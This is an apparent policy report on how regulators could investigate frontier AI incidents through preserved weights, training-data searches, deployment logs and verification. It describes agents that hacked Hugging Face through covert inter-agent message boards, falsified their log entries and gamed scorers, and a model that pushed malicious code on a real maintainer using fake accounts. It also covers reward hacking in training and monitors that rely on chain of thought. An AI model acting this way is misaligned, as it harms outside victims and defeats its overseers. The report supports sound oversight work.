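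Companies change their internal models often, so a regulator preparing for any incident would have to keep receiving copies. The developer can store them more easily. Fifty versions at two terabytes each make 100 terabytes, which costs about $30,000 a year to store at an illustrative $25 per terabyte per month. A duty to preserve would require the developer to keep each widely used version for a fixed period, and to delete nothing connected with an incident until the regulator agrees. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have continued access to older versions so that tests can be repeated.

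The duty has to cover an agent's instructions, tools and surrounding software as well as the weights. The agent's behaviour depends on all of these, so a replay with the weights alone could give a different result. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the outside evaluator Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing in September that developers should have to preserve agents' chain of thought too, according to Roll Call.

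If the model is preserved, investigators can work on site, as three researchers did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) marks where OpenAI removed information that was important to the researchers' conclusions. However, OpenAI had invited the researchers, and a regulator investigating a hostile company would want access that doesn't depend on an invitation.

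A duty to preserve evidence leaves it with the developer under investigation, whose employees could destroy it or keep the wrong version by mistake. A sealed deposit reduces this risk. The developer encrypts the weights and everything needed to run them, gives the file to an independent custodian, and splits the key into three parts so that any two can open it. The developer, the regulator and a court could hold one part each. A thief who took only the file could not use it, and the regulator could not open it alone. After an incident, the regulator and the court could open it together, even if the developer objected.

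Nobody knows whether a sealed deposit works until someone opens it. A developer might forget to include software that the model needs to run. The custodian could find such mistakes by occasionally opening a deposit in a locked room at the developer's site and checking that the model runs. Software customers have long used similar deposits of source code to protect themselves if a supplier goes out of business, but a deposit of frontier weights would need much stronger security.

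### If a developer refuses or fails

A government with its own copy of a model's weights could keep testing the model after the developer stopped cooperating. But when Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1, a copy of Mythos 5 would have been little help, because the institute needed to test the new version. A government needs the developer to cooperate again for each new model, so its copies soon become out of date.

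A legal duty to provide access deals with refusal more directly, provided that the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The minimum fine in S. 2938 may be too low. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, and a fine of $1 million is less than 4% of that. The ban on release is a much stronger incentive, and it would work equally well if the law required access on the developer's machines instead of a copy. The incentive would be weaker for a model that the company uses only internally, since the company wouldn't be asking to release it.

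A copy has more value if the developer goes bankrupt. Its engineers might leave, its cloud provider might shut off the machines, and a buyer might delete old models or neglect their security. A duty to preserve the weights does little if nobody is left to carry it out. A sealed deposit would survive the bankruptcy, but the regulator would need chips and engineers to use it. The regulator could arrange in advance to borrow both from a national laboratory, which would be cheaper than maintaining a full team for an event that may never happen.

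Foreign developers are a harder case, because a government may have no power to make them provide access or preserve anything. If the model is closed, the government can negotiate or make access a condition of selling in its market. If the model is open-weight, the government can download the weights on the day of release, as CAISI did. Keeping this copy adds almost nothing to the risk of theft, since the weights are already public. At $25 a month for each terabyte, storing a model like Kimi K3 at 8 bits a weight costs about $840 a year. The copy could become useful if the public download is removed. MacCarthy proposes that the United States ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, which would mean removing them from platforms such as Hugging Face. Other people would still have copies, and a government that had kept its own could still test what those people were able to run.

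## Inspecting the training data

S. 2938 would let the government demand a model's training data as well as its weights. Much of the data is ordinary text that examiners can read, and it can help to answer three safety questions:

- whether the developer removed the hazardous material it says it removed
- whether questions from a safety test leaked into training
- whether training rewarded the behaviour that the model later showed

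Hazardous material and leaked questions are found mostly in the text that developers collect for pre-training. Rewards come later, when the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the attempts. For agents, these tasks and scores may matter more than the text. A model can learn from the internet how people break into computers, but whether it tries to do so when a task gets difficult probably depends more on which behavior earned it high scores.

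### Searching 120 terabytes

The imaginary model in the section on compute was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is about 120 terabytes of text at four bytes a token. Storing that much text would cost about $3,000 a month at the earlier price of $25 per terabyte. A regulator could easily afford to keep a copy but couldn't read all of it.

Suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens, which makes 30 billion documents, and one in a million is hazardous. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one hazardous document is:

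1 − (1 − 10^-6)^n

If one training document in a million contains the material examiners are looking for, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 0.1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, examiners would need to sample about 3 million documents. At one document a minute, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person.

A targeted search requires much less reading. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It would flag 27,000 hazardous documents and about 30 million harmless ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous document, examiners would need to read only about 3,300 of the flagged documents, chosen at random, which would take 56 hours.

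The developer can run this search on its own machines, using a classifier that the regulator chose, and hand over the counts and a sample of the matches. This way, the regulator doesn't have to hold personal data, licensed works or trade secrets. The regulator also needs to know how much the search misses. One way to estimate this is to hide known hazardous documents in the data before the search. If the search returns 180 of 200 hidden documents, it catches about 90% of documents like those.

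Leaked test questions are easier to find because the regulator knows their exact wording. If the questions are secret, the regulator can send the developer fingerprints, called hashes, of short passages from them. It is practically impossible to recover a passage from its hash if nobody could guess the passage. The developer hashes its own data in the same way and reports any matches. This method misses paraphrases and translations, so if there are no matches, that rules out only verbatim copies.

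### What filtering can achieve

A regulator can check a developer's claim that it removed dangerous knowledge from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much such filtering achieves. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model got unfiltered data, and others got data without most of the text related to biological threats.

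The filter had two stages. A program first flagged the 8.42% of pre-training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. A small classifier could then review these documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped the review and removed every flagged document.

The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology related to biological weapons. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score about 25%. In a harder version, where the model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

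Filtering helped most when someone tampered with the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted learning the subject. Safeguards added after pre-training were more than ten times easier to undo. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke one of these safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps to undo any unlearning they tested that had left the model usable, though they used different models and attacks.

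A regulator should not treat a filter as proof that a model is safe:

- The filtered models could answer the questions when the researchers put the relevant passage in front of them, so an agent with a search tool may get around the filter.
- No safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests.
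- The models were small and weak, and the test covered facts, not the ability to carry out an attack.

The tamper resistance also has a limit, because the fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips and an attacker could run it for longer. Good training text may be harder to get, since the test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. A regulator could ask for those details. The amount removed is not very informative on its own. In the last part of training, where the researchers compared both versions of the filter, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, but the classifier judged nearly half of those harmless.

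Searches of this kind can already be used. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. If the computation grows in proportion to the data, filtering 30 trillion tokens would take about 160,000 chip-hours. That would take eight hours on the imaginary developer's cluster and cost about $470,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

### Tasks, graders and rewards

Data from later training consists of tasks, each with instructions, files and tools, a grader that scores the result, and transcripts of the model's attempts. An examiner needs all of these, because a task with harmless instructions can still reward bad behaviour if its grader checks only the final result.

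In August 2026 OpenAI described two such cases from the training of models involved in the Hugging Face breach. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a test website and make it show a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time and received a reward. In the other, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing tool, copied the original into its answer and was also rewarded. A keyword search of the instructions would have found nothing wrong with either task.

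OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts from training and testing, including the models' chain of thought. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that in one run agents had increasingly probed the systems around them. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose.

This is the best evidence so far that tasks and rewards can help explain an agent's conduct, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI reviewed its own training, using monitoring tools it had tuned to find the behaviour it already knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims only that the rewards "may have contributed" to the main model's later behaviour. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not confirm the explanation, because the earlier incidents in training were outside the scope of their six-day visit.

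A random sample of reinforcement learning transcripts is much more useful than one of pre-training text, because a behaviour usually has to be rewarded repeatedly before it shapes a model. If 1% of rewarded attempts involve cheating, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one case. A regulator could therefore ask to choose its own sample, and ask for the weekly share of rewarded attempts that the developer's monitors flagged as cheating. It could also ask which tasks no model has solved in the intended way. OpenAI concedes that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

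A harmless example shows how investigators can trace a habit to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. The investigation went roughly like this:

1. Staff counted the word in ChatGPT's answers and found that its use had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.
2. They looked at where it appeared. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblins.
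3. They compared attempts at the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour attempts with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.
4. They searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many more goblins, since developers may reuse a model's answers as training examples.

The habit of mentioning goblins had spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, so an examiner who checked only the setting where OpenAI applied the reward would have underestimated it. An examiner who searched only the fine-tuning examples would have found many mentions of goblins but not the reward that had made them more common. OpenAI removed the reward, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause.

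### Retraining without the suspect data

Finding suspicious data in a training set doesn't prove that it caused a behaviour. The most direct test is to remove the data, repeat the training and compare the two models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run classifiers over training data. In the most thorough investigations, it also wants them to be able to use this kind of test.

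Researchers already do this with small models. O'Brien and colleagues did so with models that each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, by the standard formula. The imaginary cluster could train one in 47 minutes for about $47,000. Repeating the imaginary developer's own run would take another 52 days and cost about $75 million, so no regulator could order it routinely. Training a small model instead is cheaper, but that model may never develop the behaviour investigators want to explain.

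Later stages of training are easier to repeat. If the developer saved the weights from just before the suspect stage, it can rerun only that stage, leaving out the suspect tasks. A duty to preserve models after an incident should therefore cover these earlier weights, as well as the tasks and graders.

### Proof that a dataset produced a model

All these methods assume that the developer searches the data it trained on, but a dishonest developer could run the regulator's classifier on a cleaned copy. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker of which data produced a set of weights.

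The simplest way to prove what data a model was trained on is to repeat the training. The same data, settings and random choices produce nearly the same weights, so a false account of the data would lead to different weights. But Shavit recognised that developers would probably refuse to show a checker their data and weights. Repeating a whole frontier training run is also too expensive.

Choi and colleagues used a statistical shortcut based on the fact that a model temporarily fits the examples it was just trained on unusually well. A checker with copies of the weights saved during training can therefore test whether the model was trained on a particular example at the stated time. This can support a developer's claim to have used certain data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the method is much weaker at detecting data the developer didn't mention.

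A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, so that it can't swap them later, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the committed data, such as a search for hazardous text.

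This would suit a regulator very well, but according to the survey, proofs of training are still first prototypes. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a model with 200 billion weights could take more than five hours, and a frontier run has many thousands of updates.

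Liu and Sharma propose a faster method, in which software on the developer's machines records compact fingerprints of the weights before and after each update, and of the data used. Each record is linked to the one before, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The software also repeats a random selection of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. Afterwards, a checker can test whether a particular document was in the training data.

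Suppose the software repeats 1% of updates. A developer that falsified 300 updates would have a 5% chance of escaping every check (0.99^300), but one that falsified a single update would have a 99% chance. Repeating more updates makes cheating harder but takes more compute.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It made a training run at the top of that range at most 19% longer. The same slowdown would add about ten days to the imaginary run. Nobody has shown that the method works at frontier scale. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that the developer supposedly can't copy or alter, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. That protection may be enough for scientists who want to show that their results are honest, which is the method's main purpose, but a regulator facing a company with billions of dollars at stake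 would want something stronger.

The record also has to begin when training does, so it can't help with models that already exist. It would identify the data, but the regulator would still need to search the data to judge whether it was dangerous.

### The EU's public summary

European law already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the form that providers must fill in. Its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, such as authors whose work a developer copied and people whose personal data it collected. It answers few questions about frontier risk:

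| Safety question | What the summary contains | What a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer remove hazardous material? | A general description of how it removed illegal content | The filter, its error rates and the results of a search |
| Did test questions leak into training? | The names of large public datasets and the main websites used | A search for the questions |
| Did training reward the behaviour? | A general description of synthetic data and data made by people | Tasks, graders, transcripts and scores |

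The part on illegal content covers material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content. A published paper on how a virus spreads is usually legal, so a developer could complete this part properly without saying whether it filtered out dangerous biological information.

Most of the other details are too broad to help. Providers choose one of three size ranges for their text data, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens, so the imaginary model would be in the same range as one trained on ten times as much. Providers must list the top 10% of the websites they collected from, ranked by the amount of content, but they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They must also name any model on the market that generated synthetic training data, which could help a regulator identify the "teacher" models whose compute a threshold might count.

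The summaries have also been slow to appear. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, and none came from a major provider. The AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish until August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

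The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly and fine the provider if it did not. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a provider used a specific work. To find out whether a developer's biology filter worked or its graders rewarded cheating, the office would have to send the developer a separate request for information, as the Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's breaches.

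## Deployment logs and incident records

When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, investigators need to know what it did before they turn to training data, which may help explain why. Deployment logs, the records of a model's use, were the main evidence in two inquiries into the breaches of summer 2026, one at OpenAI and one at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What a useful log contains

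A log of an ordinary chat needs little more than the questions and answers. An agent may take thousands of actions between receiving a task and finishing it, so its log needs much more:

| What to record | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| The system prompt and the task | Whether anyone had told the agent what was off limits |
| The chain of thought | What reason the agent gave for an action |
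| Tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software) and their results | What the agent did, and whether it worked |
| The time of each action | What happened first, and when staff could have stepped in |
| The model version and the safeguards in use | Whether the same thing could happen with the public product |
| Permissions, including network access | Whether the agent was allowed to do what it did |
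| The run's identity, and messages to and from other agents | Whether agents worked together |
| Summaries of earlier work | What information the agent had at that moment |
| Resets, interruptions and deletions | Whether part of the record is missing |

The summaries are easy to overlook. An agent on a long task can't fit its whole history into its input, so the software regularly replaces the history with a summary. If the summary leaves out a warning, the agent carries on without it. An investigator who had only the full history would wrongly assume the agent still had the warning.

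Permissions are useful because software can check an agent's actions against them. If the agent isn't permitted to use the internet but its log contains a reply from a public web address, something has gone wrong, whatever the agent wrote in its chain of thought.

### Why tests and internal use need logs

A regulator that asked only for logs of customer use would have learned nothing about the summer's breaches. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model available only to OpenAI staff, and it was being tested with reduced safeguards. The British incident also happened during a test.

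Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems, all during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company nearly missed one of them. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January.

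Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for its earlier search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, and that search missed the set of transcripts with the fourth incident. A regulator should therefore ask how a company searched its logs and what the search could have missed.

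Logs are also of little use if nobody reads them in time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. UK AISI noticed its incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report* acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

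### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They and the company agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

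The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

METR had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also used about $400,000 of free computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, because most transcripts were far too long for people to read, with many running to millions of tokens.

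| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about the limits on their task, and what kinds of messages they sent |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who organised the work and in what order, and that agents had falsified some records |

During the first visit they also received a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and METR pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

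### How a wider set of transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's website. This is a sensible way to find the agents that carried out an attack, but it can miss agents that prepared or organised it.

The investigators used the message board to check how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then did the same with about 300 messages concerning the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

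For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader rule and supplied the transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the likely agent behind another six. Since they could not trace only one message in 100, agents outside the supplied set probably wrote less than about 5% of the messages. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, and METR estimates that they covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

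The wider set let the investigators trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so work out how the larger projects had developed. After the second visit, they had been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, was part of the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They had previously taken it for a stage in a project.

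A regulator can use the same check whenever it has two records of the same events. In this case, OpenAI provided more data because of the check. The company had earlier declined a request for broader datasets because assembling them would have taken too long.

### What the logs established

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

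The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motives. In July, The Decoder reported that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected a program to read their transcripts and reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI was not running such a check. A company that thought its agents wanted the answers might only have protected the answers better, leaving the main reason for the attack in place.

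Agents wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway to help the group cheat. METR searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered doing so.

METR concluded on OpenAI's seventh question that the test had contributed. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. An agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which could run for days.

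The model's weights would have been a poor substitute for these records. An examiner could have used the weights to study how one copy of the model behaves, but not to learn that 700 copies had worked together in July or what each had done.

### What the investigators could not find out

Missing records caused some of the gaps. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent looked up the time, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also never learned why a large group of agents, including the main organisers of the attack, all stopped at once early on 12 July.

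OpenAI had also erased earlier evidence while fixing a crash. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared store. The company investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which deleted the messages agents had left in the old one. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were messaging each other again by 8 July. METR saw one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent had found an earlier message board.

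OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and blocked researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved with a solvable task or a clearer warning. A regulator with the power to reopen a preserved model could have run those tests.

The agreement excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI's researchers told METR that agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the period under investigation began on 26 June.

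**Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public one. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

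The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so a deceptive action could appear harmless in its summary. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A regulator could reduce this risk by having another company's model read the same transcripts.

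**Falsified entries.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. An earlier METR search for deception had missed the practice. Developers should therefore keep the main log on a system the agent can't alter, and compare it with records that other people hold. Hugging Face, for example, had its own evidence and counted about 17,600 automated actions.

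Some readers objected that METR should have withdrawn when it could not see how the coordination began. That seems too strict, because METR stated the limits clearly and its findings about July don't depend on what happened in May. But the gap is a good reason not to treat the report as an explanation of why the agents behaved as they did. Arnold and Llerena argue in *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation* that an agency should be able to investigate AI incidents fully. Such an agency could set its own questions and dates, which METR could not.

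### Replaying the British incident

Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, the British institute could still use the main model involved. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models and found unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The logs contained its actions and its reasoning, in which it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the test. In August, UK AISI could not say to what extent the model had believed the situation was fictional.

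The logs also couldn't show whether this mistake had caused the attack. If it had, correcting the mistake should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this as follows:

1. They took the summary of the model's earlier work from just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added facts to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
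3. They let the model continue from the edited summary. Another program invented realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

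The model's apparent mistake therefore doesn't fully explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues think it probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all the ones they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

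A monitor that relies on chain of thought may accept an agent's claim that its target is simulated and raise no alarm. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. Comparing an agent's permissions with its network traffic avoids this problem.

The institute also wanted to know whether the behaviour was a rare accident. It built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

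| Model | Share of runs | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
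| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column changes how a regulator should interpret the scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. GPT-5.5 might behave worse if the attack were easier or the model were more capable.

Replays also have weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which could explain their low scores. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose of the run 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. The researchers also lacked information about its training, so they could only suggest that training had favoured finishing tasks over respecting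 limits.

The institute did all this without a copy of the weights. It needed the same version of the model, its full chain of thought, the option to switch off its filters, and the logs to reconstruct the situation.

### METR's proposal for investigations

In July, shortly before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what investigators need. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents at several developers.

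A full investigation would establish what happened and then look for the cause. It would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was one of the shorter kind:

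| What METR wants for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Nearly all the relevant transcripts, for one week in July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
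| Retraining without suspect data, in the most thorough cases | None |

Investigators don't need to hold the weights for anything on the list, but most of it requires the developer's long-term cooperation, and a company under investigation has good reasons to end that cooperation early. A regulator could adopt the list as the standard for serious incidents and make it compulsory.

It would also need a way to choose which incidents deserve this treatment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and on what it did to avoid detection. An agent that used slightly more computing time than it should have and admitted doing so would score low on both. The worst British run would score high on both, because the agent attacked a stranger's project and then edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

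### When a company has to report

The Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable under California's SB 53, even though it involved hundreds of agents and a real victim. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident)
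- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three require serious harm, and there is no sign that the breach injured anyone or did damage on that scale. Whether the fourth applies is debatable. The agents falsified records, but METR found that these were meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. The exception for tests may not apply, because ExploitGym is designed to bring out hacking ability rather than deception. The company would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and could honestly conclude that it did not.

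The EU's code of practice is broader in that it calls for a first report within five days of a company learning of a serious cybersecurity breach connected with its model, even if no one was killed or injured. It is less clear how this applies to a research model that never reached the market.

A reporting threshold based on harm also excludes near misses. In the British case, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. A regulator would learn more from a rule based on conduct, such as a duty to report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission or tampers with its own logs. This would produce more reports, so minor cases could go into a quarterly list and only serious ones would need a report within days.

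California's 15-day deadline also runs from the day a company discovers an incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so even a strict deadline would have given the state no warning for seven months. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep and search logs, because otherwise a company that searches less carefully will find fewer incidents to report.

Companies sometimes disclose more than they have to. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six further reports OpenAI published. Voluntary reports are useful, but a regulator can't tell from their number whether one company has more incidents than another or just reports more of them.

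### Privacy and retention

Customers tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so a regulator should not collect their conversations in bulk. Test logs contain much less personal information, and they were the important ones in the summer's incidents. When a regulator needs information about customer use, it can usually ask for counts and alerts first, then for specific conversations connected with an incident.

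Even test logs can identify people outside the test, as the British logs did. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a workable arrangement in which a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

The Anthropic case is a reason to keep logs of tests and internal agents for at least a year, since a company with a six-month limit would have deleted the evidence of the January incident before anyone looked for it. Storage would cost too little to be a serious objection. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 50,000 tokens each, they would take up about 96 terabytes and cost about $2,400 a month to store at the earlier price. Customers' conversations could have a shorter limit, but the developer would have to stop deleting any connected with an incident, just as it would have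 to preserve the model involved.

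## Checking that the information is true and complete

A regulator gets most of its information about frontier AI from the companies it oversees. Anthropic searched its own logs for incidents, and OpenAI chose the first transcripts that investigators of the Hugging Face breach received. This information can be wrong because someone made a mistake, picked a flattering example or lied. Simple checks can catch mistakes and flattering examples, but a careful lie usually takes more work to expose.

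### Checks from cheap to expensive

The easiest check is to compare two records of the same fact, preferably made by different people for different purposes. METR compared the public and private texts of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one left out how close the estimated speed-up was to twofold. Both texts came from Anthropic, so the comparison could expose selective wording but not an error that appeared in both.

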